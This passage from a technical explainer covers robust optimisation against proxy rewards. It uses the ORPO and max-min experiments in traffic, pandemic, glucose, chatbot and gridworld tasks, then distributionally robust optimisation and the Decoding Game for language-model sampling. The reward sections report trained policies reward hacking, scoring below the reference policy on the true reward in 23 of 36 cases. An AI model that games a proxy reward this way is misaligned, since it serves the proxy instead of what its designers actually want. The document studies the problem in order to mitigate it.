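|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63.3 | −682,000 |
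| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |

The max-min policy has the best worst case in every environment except the gridworld. There it spends less time in unvisited states than the other policies do, so it would outperform them if the rewards in those states were low enough.

However, all these numbers are negative, so none of the policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, and each does worse in the game than a copy of it would. The low correlations partly explain this. With r = 0.3, a policy's density ratio needs a correlation above 0.95 with the proxy before the guarantee turns positive, which is unlikely when the car can only speed up or slow down. But training could in principle have produced a copy of the reference policy, so it also fell well short of solving the game.

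The policies did much better under the actual true reward:

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better estimate | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |

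Max-min beat the reference policy in all five environments. ORPO scored higher than max-min in three of them but fell below the reference policy in the pandemic task. The ensemble reached 16.12 on the chatbot task. The lower bound does not explain these gains, which are evidence about five particular true rewards.

For the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations with the proxy, and averaged each policy's return over them. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. In the gridworld, with 20 sampled rewards, it had the highest average at every correlation.

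### Rewards built from known features

An adversary that can choose any reward with the right correlation may pick one that makes no sense. The *linear max-min* variant allows only weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary then chooses a few weights instead of a value for every state and action. The weights have a closed-form solution once the features are rescaled to be uncorrelated, but the multipliers still need a numerical search.

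Against this weaker adversary, linear max-min guaranteed an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. The worst cases were −0.06 and −1.11 for max-min, and −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO. So a designer who knows the right features can get a positive guarantee.

In both tasks, though, the true reward used a feature that the proxy lacked: commute time in the traffic task and political cost in the pandemic task. When the adversary could use the true reward's features, linear max-min's guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17, while max-min's stayed the same to two decimal places.

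Liu and colleagues suggest that designers inspect the adversary's weights to find the weak points of a proxy. In traffic, the distance between cars usually got the largest weight. The weights need careful reading, however, because the method requires them to be non-negative only on the rescaled features, and a positive weight on a rescaled feature can correspond to a negative weight on an original one.

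### A wrong r and a poor estimate of occupancy

The guarantee still holds for any policy with a positive proxy gain if the real correlation is higher than the r a designer assumed, but it can fail if the correlation is lower. In the ten-action example, if the real correlation is 0.3, the quantilizer's worst case drops from 0.115 to −0.30, but the straight-line strategy still gains 0.19.

The trained policies were far more sensitive. In traffic, the policy trained with r = 0.3 had a worst case of −268 at a correlation of 0.3 and −2,795 at 0.1. The policy trained with r = 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330 at 0.9 and −301,000 at 0.1. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value of r.

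Their full results show a more serious problem. They trained max-min policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the chatbot. In 23 of the 36 cases, the average true reward was below the reference policy's, which is reward hacking by definition. The theory predicts that a small r should keep an agent close to the reference policy, because the proxy is then a very unreliable guide to the true reward. But with r = 0.1 the policies scored −1,428 in traffic, −18.5 in the pandemic task, −169 thousand in the glucose task and 0.13 in the gridworld, all much worse than the reference.

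The formula strongly favours copying at r = 0.1, so the fault must lie in the training. A likely cause is the estimate of the density ratio. Both algorithms compute it with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio. A discriminator that can't distinguish the agent from the reference policy has a loss of 2 · log 2, about 1.39.

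Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code learned almost nothing in the traffic task, where its loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training. With many more updates, the loss fell below 0.2. Better training cut the share of time that ORPO's policy spent in unvisited states from 0.038% to 0.018%, and max-min reduced it to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator in the glucose task and found it accurate.

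More training doesn't fully solve the problem. It lowered ORPO's true reward in traffic and the gridworld. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, the discriminator detected no unvisited states, perhaps because it couldn't recognise them. The error bound that Liu and colleagues prove shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. ORPO also clips the discriminator's output and discards the most extreme 1% at each end when it estimates χ². This keeps training stable but weakens the penalty where the density ratio is largest.

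### How a designer could know r

Liu and colleagues' selection rule treats r as a setting to tune. It worked reasonably well, since the policies it selected all beat the reference despite many failures at other values of r. But a policy's worst case at an assumed r is not evidence that the assumed value is correct.

To estimate r, a designer can sample behaviour from the reference policy, have people judge its true value and calculate the correlation between those judgements and the proxy. If 100 judged samples give a correlation of 0.6, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. The designer can then use the lower end, which reduces the straight-line strategy's guarantee in the ten-action example from 0.38 to 0.29. Suitable judgements may already exist in fields such as medicine, education and law. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2025) consider combining a proxy with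 a small amount of expert data in such fields in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*

The prediction error of a learned reward model gives another estimate of the correlation r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. Their argument supports the stronger bound √(1 − ε), so an error of 36% of the variance ensures a correlation of at least 0.8.

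Like estimates of η and κ, either estimate of r can miss a rare disaster. If an action with a base probability of one in a million has a true value 1,000 standard deviations below the average of the rest, including it lowers a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.42.

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to avoid choosing a single r. For each r, one could compare a policy's worst case with the best worst case that any policy achieves at that r, then pick the policy whose largest shortfall across all r is smallest. They haven't tested this, and it would still need an accurate estimate of the density ratio.

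## Distributionally robust optimisation: an adversary who chooses the data distribution

In the games so far, the adversary changed what an action was worth. In many decisions, the agent knows the value of every outcome but not its probability. Suppose an orchard owner decides each evening whether to cover the trees. Covering them costs 1.5, and a frost does damage worth 10 to uncovered trees. Frost came on 10 of the last 100 nights. At that rate, leaving the trees uncovered loses an average of 1 per night, which is less than the cost of covering them, but covering them is the better choice if the true probability of frost is above 0.15.

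*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) lets the adversary, often called nature, choose the probabilities. Write ℓ(x, z) for the loss from decision x when the outcome is z. The agent solves

min_x max_Q E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)],

where Q comes from an uncertainty set of distributions. The agent now minimises a loss, so the game value is an upper bound on its expected loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

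The expected loss is the sum over outcomes z of Q(z) · ℓ(x, z). For a fixed decision x, this is linear in Q however the loss depends on the outcome, so the earlier results about costs carry over. Replacing a set of distributions with its convex hull leaves every decision's guarantee unchanged, and Sion's theorem applies if the set of decisions and the loss are convex and the continuity and compactness conditions hold.

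### From a ball of distributions to a penalty

The usual uncertainty set is a "ball" that contains every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution P, such as the observed frequencies. Suppose nature may choose any Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. For any θ > 0, define a tilted distribution that gives more weight to outcomes with higher losses:

Q_θ(z) = P(z) · exp(ℓ(z)/θ)/M, where M = E_P[exp(ℓ/θ)].

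Writing out the KL divergence of Q from Q_θ and rearranging gives

E_Q[ℓ] = θ · log M + θ · KL(Q‖P) − θ · KL(Q‖Q_θ).

The last divergence is never negative and KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ, so the expected loss is at most θ · log M + θρ for every θ. Nature reaches this limit by choosing Q_θ with the θ that makes its divergence from P exactly ρ. With finitely many outcomes, such a θ exists unless ρ is large enough for nature to put all the probability on the worst outcomes, and the formula then holds in the limit as θ approaches zero. The worst-case expected loss is therefore

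the minimum over θ > 0 of θ · log E_P[exp(ℓ/θ)] + θρ.

In the orchard, a radius of 0.044 lets nature raise the probability of frost from 0.1 to 0.2. The minimum is at θ = 12.3. The worst-case loss for uncovered trees is 2, so the owner should cover them.

The agent only has to search over one number, θ, however many outcomes there are. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) uses this to evaluate actions when a model's parameters are unknown. It samples parameter values, computes an action's loss at each and solves for the worst-case weights. In some problems the worst-case distribution also has a simple form. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H₂ Synthesis* (2026) treats control of a system under normally distributed disturbances with a quadratic loss, where the tilted distribution is also normal. For example, if the disturbance has variance 1 and the loss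 is its square, a radius of 0.153 lets nature double the variance. If the loss is heavy-tailed, the worst case is infinite however small the ball, for the same reason that a KL penalty on a language model fails.

A chi-squared ball leads to a penalty on variability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind ORPO's bound, if χ²(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, then

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + √(ρ · Var_P[ℓ]).

Nature reaches this bound by changing each outcome's probability in proportion to how far its loss is from the average, provided no probability becomes negative. If we instead subtract θ per unit of χ² from nature's payoff, the penalty added to the average loss is Var_P[ℓ]/(4θ), a multiple of the variance itself. The loss from uncovered trees has variance 9, so a radius of 0.11 again gives a worst case of 2.

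The KL and chi-squared balls behave alike when they are small. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (2020) writes each divergence as the average of a function of the density ratio w, using w log w − w + 1 for KL and (w − 1)²/2 for chi-squared. These functions nearly agree when w is close to 1, so a small KL ball adds roughly √(2ρ · Var_P[ℓ]) to the expected loss. In the orchard, this approximation gives 0.89, while the exact increase is 1.

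Neither divergence takes account of how similar two outcomes are, and a KL ball around observed data contains only outcomes that have already occurred. If the orchard's records showed no frost, frost would have probability zero throughout the ball. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recommend a different measure partly for this reason. The *Wasserstein distance* treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the work needed to reshape it into the other. The type-1 distance is

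W₁(P, Q) = the minimum of E[‖Z − Z′‖],

where Z has distribution P, Z′ has distribution Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. The type-2 distance averages the squared distance moved and then takes the square root.

Suppose the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance between outcomes. If nature moves the probability by an average distance of at most ε, the expected loss rises by at most εK. For a linear model, K measures the size of the coefficients. Suppose a model predicts 3a − 2b from inputs a and b, its loss is the absolute error, and nature can move only the inputs. If we measure a move by the larger of the two changes, K is 3 + 2 = 5, so ε = 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 to the worst-case expected error. With Euclidean distance, K is √13, or about 3.6, and the penalty is 0.36. The first penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, as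 in lasso regression.

Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the type-1 penalty is exact when the loss is convex in the outcome and outcomes can take any real value. For higher types, they prove an upper bound that also penalises the loss's derivatives and matches the worst case only approximately, for small balls.

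### A limit on nature or a price

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann credit the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent with adapting robust control to economic problems in which the decision maker distrusts the model. Hansen and Sargent use two games. In the *constraint game*, nature may choose any distribution within a KL ball. In the *multiplier game*, nature may choose any distribution but pays a price θ for each unit of divergence:

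min_x max_Q { E_Q[ℓ] − θ · KL(Q‖P) }.

By the identity above, nature's best choice is Q_θ and the inner maximum is θ · log M. This is the formula for the value of the KL-regularised game with 1/θ in place of β, except that the penalty for departing from the reference now applies to nature.

If a decision and Q_θ form a saddle point of the multiplier game, they also form one in the constraint game whose radius is KL(Q_θ‖P). But two decisions can rank differently in the two games. At θ = 12.3, leaving the trees uncovered has a loss of 1.45 in the multiplier game, which is better than the 1.5 for covering them. In the constraint game with radius 0.044, leaving them uncovered has a loss of 2, so covering ranks first, although nature chooses the same probability of frost against uncovered trees in both games. The loss for uncovered trees is 0.55 lower in the multiplier game because a penalty of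 that size is subtracted from nature's payoff.

The multiplier value therefore bounds the true loss only once the designer adds θ times the divergence of the true distribution from P, which again requires an estimate of how wrong the model is.

### Equilibria between an estimator and nature

*Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation* (Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019) studies a statistician who estimates an unknown signal from a noisy linear measurement and wants to minimise the mean square error. Nature chooses the distribution of the signal from one type-2 Wasserstein ball and the distribution of the noise from another, and the signal and noise must be independent. If both balls are centred on normal distributions, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the statistician's strategy is affine (a fixed multiple of the measurement plus a constant) and nature's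 least favourable distributions are normal.

Suppose the signal and noise are both standard normal in the reference distribution, and the measurement is their sum. The best estimate of the signal is half the measurement, with a mean square error of 0.5. If nature may move the signal's distribution by 0.5, it keeps the distribution normal and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. The statistician responds by multiplying the measurement by 0.69 instead of 0.5, and the worst-case mean square error is 0.69.

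Sion's theorem does not apply directly, because a mixture of product distributions need not be a product distribution, so nature's set is not convex. Nguyen and colleagues bound the game's value from above by restricting the statistician to affine estimators and enlarging nature's set, and from below by restricting nature to normal distributions. The two bounds are equal, so neither player does worse under its restriction. Solving a convex program gives the equilibrium, and the main results also hold for other elliptical distributions.

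The choice of ball affects whether robustness changes the agent's behaviour. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering* (2018) compares a Wasserstein ball with a KL ball around the joint distribution of signal and measurement. With the KL ball, nature makes the signal vary in ways that the agent cannot infer from the measurement. The best estimator is therefore the ordinary Bayesian one for the reference distribution, whatever the radius, although a larger ball raises the worst-case error.

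Shafiee and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in a much wider class of games, with a general cost of moving probability in place of a Wasserstein distance. Their main assumptions are:

- The set of decisions is convex, and the loss is convex in the decision.
- The loss doesn't jump up at the limit of a sequence of decisions or jump down at the limit of a sequence of outcomes.
- The decisions form a compact set, or extreme decisions have high expected losses under some distribution in the ball.
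- The loss grows more slowly with distance than the cost of moving probability does.

They also need mild conditions to keep the relevant averages finite. The convexity assumption excludes most neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) contains a later existence proof for sets that combine Wasserstein and KL limits.

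The growth condition ensures that nature has a best choice. Without it, there may be none. Suppose the reference distribution puts all its probability on outcome 0, and the loss is zero for outcomes up to 1 and z − 1 for larger outcomes z. In a type-1 ball of radius 0.1, nature can move probability 0.1/z to outcome z, which gives an expected loss of 0.1 · (1 − 1/z). Nature can always increase this by moving a smaller probability further, but the expected loss only approaches 0.1 and never reaches it. There is therefore no least favourable distribution, though 0.1 is still a valid upper bound.

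Shafiee and colleagues can compute both players' strategies with finite convex programs if the reference distribution is a finite sample, the loss is the maximum of several functions that are convex in the decision and concave in the outcome, and some further technical conditions hold. Nature splits each data point into at most one point per function. The absolute error is the maximum of two such functions, so with 100 data points the least favourable distribution has at most 200 points.

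This distribution has to be hard for every decision the agent could make, unlike nature's best response to one particular decision. In an image-classification task, Shafiee and colleagues found that the altered images in nature's best response could fool only the algorithm, while those in its equilibrium strategy could fool a human.

### When the ball contains the true distribution

If the true distribution lies in the ball, the expected loss under it can't exceed the worst case over the ball. So if the ball is built from data by a method that captures the true distribution with probability 1 − δ, the game value is an upper bound on the agent's true expected loss with confidence 1 − δ. The bound holds for all decisions at once, so it remains valid after the agent has picked the decision that looks best. Minimising the average loss on the data gives no such guarantee, because of the optimizer's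 curse.

Suppose the orchard's nights are independent draws. With frost on 10 of 100 nights, the owner can be 95% confident that the probability of frost is below about 0.16. Leaving the trees uncovered then has a worst-case loss of 1.6, so the owner should cover them. With frost on 100 of 1,000 nights, the limit falls to about 0.12 and the worst-case loss falls to 1.2, so the owner can leave them uncovered.

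Coverage is harder with many variables. The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues reports that the type-1 Wasserstein distance between a sample of size N and the true distribution shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/m) for data with m dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius needed for coverage takes 1,024 times as much data. A KL ball of any radius around the sample excludes the true distribution if the sample has missed even one possible outcome.

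As with a KL penalty, the bound can hold even if the true distribution lies outside the set. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtains a finite-sample guarantee that avoids the dependence on dimension by analysing how much the loss varies. According to the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, if the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the sample size N grows, robustness acts as a regulariser whose effect is comparable to the sampling error. The effect becomes negligible if the radius shrinks faster.

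The confidence level covers only sampling error. If next winter is colder than the ones in the records, the owner needs a larger ball, but cannot work out from the old data how much larger.

### Adversarial transition probabilities

In a sequential problem, nature can choose how likely each action is to lead to each next state. How much harm it can do depends on whether it can make these choices independently and on what each player can observe. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes every morning and delivers on time only if the chosen route is open. If nature can block each route separately, it blocks both and the driver is never on time. If exactly one route is blocked each day, the driver can toss a coin and be on time on half the days on average. If the same route is blocked every day and the driver remembers what happened, at most one delivery is late.

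Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call nature *SA-rectangular* when it chooses separately for every state and action. It is *S-rectangular* when it chooses separately for every state but must respect some link between the actions there, as when exactly one route is blocked. They ask when the agent's guarantee satisfies a robust *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state as

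max over action probabilities, min over transition probabilities, of E[reward now + γ · value of the next state],

where γ is the discount factor. This equation treats nature as if it could choose again on every visit to a state. It therefore undervalues the third case, where the driver can learn which route is blocked.

Wang and colleagues classify 36 cases by how nature's choices are linked, whether nature's set is convex, whether the agent can randomise, and whether each player can use the whole history, only the time and current state, or only the current state. The equation holds in 31 of them. In each of the other five, the agent can use more information than nature, and either nature's set is not convex or the agent can't randomise.

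When both players choose from convex sets and one of the sets is compact, Sion's theorem lets us swap the maximum and minimum in the equation. The equation then holds whatever the players observe, and the agent has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. In the driver's problem, the convex hull of nature's set includes a choice that leaves each route open on a random half of the days. The guarantee then falls to half the deliveries, because the driver has nothing to learn. Taking the convex hull left the guarantee unchanged in a single decision because the payoff was linear in nature's choice, but the total payoff over many days is not linear in a choice that nature makes once and applies every day.

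If nature's choices in different states are linked, the Bellman equation does not hold in general. In Kosoy's game, the adversary has a single budget for all states, but the game can still be solved efficiently because the adversary chooses only the costs, not the transitions.

Wang and colleagues recommend SA-rectangular models for problems such as driving through a junction, where turning left and turning right lead to unrelated surroundings. An S-rectangular model suits a shop ordering stock, because nature shouldn't be able to adjust today's demand to the size of the order. They also suggest that an adversary with a memory can be useful even when nobody is hostile, since it can represent hidden conditions missing from the agent's description of the state.

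*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) puts a separate KL ball around the transition probabilities for each state-action pair. The one-dimensional search from the orchard example, with the signs reversed, then gives the worst-case value of the next state.

### Finding an equilibrium by repeated play

When a game has no closed-form solution, a computer can approximate its solution by playing the game many times. A player's *regret* is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves and what the player earned. A *no-regret* algorithm makes the average regret per round approach zero.

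In the template game, let g be the average payoff after many rounds. If the agent's average regret is at most a, no strategy earns more than g + a against the adversary's average cost. If the adversary's average regret is at most b, the agent's average strategy guarantees at least g − b. Both statements rely on the payoff being linear in each player's choice. The guarantee and the upper bound differ by at most a + b, so the average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

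In the game with X, Y and Z, the agent can start with equal probabilities and, after each round, raise the probabilities of the actions that scored well after costs. The adversary responds by putting its whole budget of 6 on the agent's most probable action. X and Y keep overtaking each other, while the probability of Z falls towards zero. For X and Y to stay level, the adversary has to put its budget on X in two thirds of the rounds, so its average cost approaches the equilibrium cost, (4, 2, 0), even though it never chooses that cost in any single round.

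The adversary in this example needs no learning algorithm, because a player who always makes the best response has no regret. Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, use this to handle an adversary with too many strategies to list. Their agent has a probability distribution over possible decision problems, for instance over how a patient might respond to treatment. In each round the computer draws N problems from this distribution, the adversary keeps the k on which the current policy does worst, and one of those is chosen at random without the agent seeing which. The agent maximises its average performance when k = N, and concentrates on the worst cases when k = 1 and N is large.

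In each round, the adversary only has to evaluate the current policy on N problems, and the agent then updates its regrets. After T rounds, Chen and Bowling's bound on the distance from equilibrium is proportional to 1/√T, and it doesn't depend on how many strategies the adversary has. The bound holds with high probability for the policy from a randomly chosen round, so the agent doesn't have to average its policies.

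The agent's best response can be the hard part to compute. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (Wilder, 2018) considers an agent that chooses a set of items, such as roads on which to place checkpoints, when nature picks the true objective from a list. Each objective has diminishing returns, so an item adds less to a larger set. In earlier methods, nature ran a no-regret algorithm and the agent responded by adding items greedily. These methods store a number for every objective, which is impractical if there is an objective for each path an attacker could take through a network. Wilder's algorithm needs only a way to find the worst objective against a given random choice of items, but it guarantees only (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%, of the best possible worst-case payoff, minus a small error.

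## Text generation: an adversary who distorts the model's probabilities

A language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far, a *decoding rule* picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added. The probabilities are estimates, and decoding can also be treated as a game in which nature distorts them.

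### Why the likeliest text is bad text

*Greedy decoding* takes the likeliest token at every step. *Beam search* keeps several partial texts and looks for one with a high overall probability. Both can do well in translation or coding, but in open-ended writing they tend to repeat themselves. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) asked GPT-2 Large to continue a story about unicorns, and beam search wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. For most phrases they tried, each repetition made the next one more probable.

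Sampling directly from the model's probabilities gives incoherent text instead. Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose total probability is too high. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that the model can't rule any of them out because its last step, the softmax, gives every token a nonzero probability. If the tail has a total probability of 5% at each step, a 200-token text will contain about ten tokens from it.

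The usual remedy is to cut off the tail and renormalise, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least p, so it keeps few tokens when the probability is concentrated and many when it is spread out. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), nucleus sampling is the default in deployed conversational systems.

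### The Decoding Game

Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024), in *Decoding Game*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025, derive truncation from a zero-sum game. Let m(i) be the model's probability for token i and t(i) the true probability, meaning how often that token follows in natural language. The strategist chooses a distribution ξ over tokens, and nature, knowing ξ, chooses t:

max_ξ min_t E_ξ[log t], where ½ · (the sum over i of |t(i) − m(i)|) ≤ ε.

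The payoff is the expected log-probability that the true distribution assigns to the token the strategist draws. Distance is measured by *total variation*, so nature may move at most ε of probability from some tokens to others.

If the strategist ever uses a token with m(i) ≤ ε, nature can make that token impossible, and the payoff is minus infinity. The strategist therefore has to drop all such tokens. Nature does best to take the whole ε from one of the others, because the logarithm falls faster as a probability shrinks. Lowering a token from 0.4 to 0.325 reduces its log-probability by 0.21, and lowering it again to 0.25 reduces it by a further 0.26. Nature gives the probability it takes to a token the strategist doesn't use. The strategist's guarantee is then

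E_ξ[log m] − max_i ξ(i) · log(m(i)/(m(i) − ε)).

Chen and colleagues write the penalty as ε · max_i ξ(i)/w(i), where

w(i) = ε / log(m(i)/(m(i) − ε)).

They prove that, if ε is at least the model's lowest token probability and below its highest, the best strategy keeps a number of the most probable tokens and plays them in proportion to w. These proportions make nature's possible attacks on the kept tokens equally damaging. As in the quantilizer game, the strategist should keep adding the next most probable token as long as its score, here log m(i), is at least the guarantee so far.

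### One step by hand

Suppose the text so far is "The plant needs more", the model gives "water" probability 0.4, "light" 0.3, "space" 0.2 and "salt" 0.1, and ε is 0.15. "Salt" is ruled out because the adversary can reduce its probability to zero.

Playing only "water" guarantees log 0.25 = −1.386. The log-probability of "light" is −1.204, which is higher, so the strategist adds it. The weights are w = 0.319 for "water" and 0.216 for "light", which gives probabilities of 0.596 and 0.404 and a guarantee of −1.313. The log-probability of "space" is −1.609, which is below this guarantee, so the strategist stops without adding it, even though nature couldn't have made "space" impossible.

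| Rule | Water | Light | Space | Salt | Expected log m | Penalty | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.470 | −1.386 |
| Optimal | 0.596 | 0.404 | 0 | 0 | −1.033 | 0.280 | −1.313 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 | −1.040 | 0.297 | −1.337 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 | −1.166 | 0.308 | −1.474 |
| Full sampling | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.280 | unlimited | none |

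This game has no saddle point as it stands, because the payoff is concave in nature's choice and Sion's theorem requires it to be quasi-convex. If nature had to commit first, it would lower "water" and "light" to 0.275 each, and the strategist could get log 0.275 = −1.291. If nature may randomise, the game has a saddle point. Nature then moves 0.15 of probability to "salt", taking it from "water" with probability 0.84 or from "light" with probability 0.16, and no strategy can get more than −1.313 against this mixture.

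### In what sense truncation is approximately optimal

The theorem's strategy cuts off the tail exactly but only approximately renormalises the remaining probabilities. When ε is small compared with m(i), log(m(i)/(m(i) − ε)) is close to ε/m(i), so w(i) equals m(i) to first order. Replacing w by m gives ordinary renormalisation. The result is the quantilizer game with log m as the proxy, m as the base distribution and ε as the error budget. The next term makes w(i) roughly m(i) − ε/2, so the exact strategy gives the most likely tokens slightly more probability than renormalising does. The approximation is poor for tokens whose probability is only just above ε. At ε = 0.15, a token with m = 0.16 has a weight of only 0.054.

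The theorem also has its own cut-off, rather than a fixed number of tokens or a fixed total probability. Under its conditions, choosing ε at each step can't always recover nucleus sampling, although Chen and colleagues say it can. Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps three tokens. In the game, the second token is included only if ε is at least 0.2, because otherwise the first is still more probable after nature's worst attack. The third is included only if ε is below 0.15, so no ε keeps all three. The theorem therefore supports the general form of top-k and nucleus sampling, but it doesn't show that either is close to optimal at the settings people use.

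Renormalising also depends on the choice of payoff. If we replace log t by another increasing, concave function f(t), the first-order weights become 1/f′(m). These are proportional to m only when f is the logarithm, up to scaling and a constant. Chen and colleagues use a family of functions with a parameter τ that gives weights of m^(1/τ), where τ = 1 is the logarithm. This is *temperature* sampling. A τ above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a τ below 1 sharpens them.

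Finding the best strategy for a whole text would take time exponential in its number of tokens, so Chen and colleagues solve the game separately at each step. They prove that this method has the best worst case, over all possible models, among rules that don't look ahead at the model's later predictions. For a particular model, a rule that looks ahead could do better.

### The experiments

Chen and colleagues turned the first-order solution into a decoding rule called *Game sampling*. They gave six models the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 web articles and had them generate up to 256 more. They measured repetition, perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to the model) and MAUVE, which scores how closely the generated texts as a group resemble human ones, up to a maximum of 1. For each decoding rule, they reported the settings with the highest MAUVE score.

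The table gives these scores. Basis-aware sampling is a truncation rule from *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023), which derives it from a known source of error in language models. The last column gives the better of the two scores reported for Game sampling with the log-likelihood payoff.

| Model | Greedy | Full sampling | Nucleus | Basis-aware | Game, best τ | Game, τ = 1 |
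|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.016 | 0.845 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.746 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.029 | 0.848 | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.945 | 0.858 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.039 | 0.931 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.826 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.065 | 0.942 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.861 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.043 | 0.798 | 0.806 | 0.826 | 0.833 | 0.664 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.537 | 0.813 | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.842 |

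Game sampling has or ties for the highest score on four of the six models. On GPT-2 XL, its perplexity of 11.3 is also the closest to the 12.3 of human text. Nucleus sampling has a perplexity of 14.6, full sampling 23.5 and greedy decoding 2.4.

These results barely test the theorem, however, because the best settings fall outside its conditions. They all have ε at 0.95 or 0.99 and τ between 1.5 and 2.5. The theorem requires ε to be below the model's highest token probability, a condition that Chen and colleagues say they relaxed to get better results. With τ above 1, the payoff no longer falls to minus infinity, and the theorem then applies only if ε is below the probability of the least likely token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so that probability is at most 0.00002. With the log-likelihood payoff, the one that justifies renormalising, Game sampling does worse than nucleus sampling on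 every model and worse than full sampling on four.

The margins over nucleus sampling are also small, at most 0.005 except on GPT-J-6B. Game sampling has two settings to tune where nucleus sampling has one, which can affect the comparison. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, recount that another rule, min-p, lost its reported advantage when researchers gave every rule an equal range of settings.

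### What the value guarantees

If the true distribution is within ε of the model's at every step, the expected true log-probability of each token is at least the value of that step's game. In the plant example, the token's true probability has a geometric mean of at least exp(−1.313), or 0.27, compared with 0.25 for greedy decoding. For a whole text, the values of the steps add up. But if the model's highest token probability is ε or less at any step the text can reach, nature can make any token impossible there, and the whole text has no guarantee. At ε = 0.95, this happens wherever the model gives no token a probability above 0.95.

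The guarantee covers only how likely people would be to write the text. People can be more likely to write a popular misconception than its correction, or a cliché than a good sentence. The game penalises repetition only when it makes the text less likely under the true probabilities.

The payoff is also open to doubt. When the model is exactly right (ε = 0), greedy decoding is the best strategy in the one-step game, so in this game greedy decoding fails only because of errors in the model. But people don't write the most likely word every time, so greedy text would differ from human text even if the model were perfect. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) assumes that the model's predictions converge to the true ones, and finds that the right decoding rule still depends on what the text is for.

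### Rival explanations and later evidence

Finlayson and colleagues had already given a simpler reason to truncate. If the model overestimates probabilities by a limited amount, any token to which it assigns a probability above a suitable threshold must have a true probability above zero. Their argument doesn't cover what to do with the tokens that remain after truncation.

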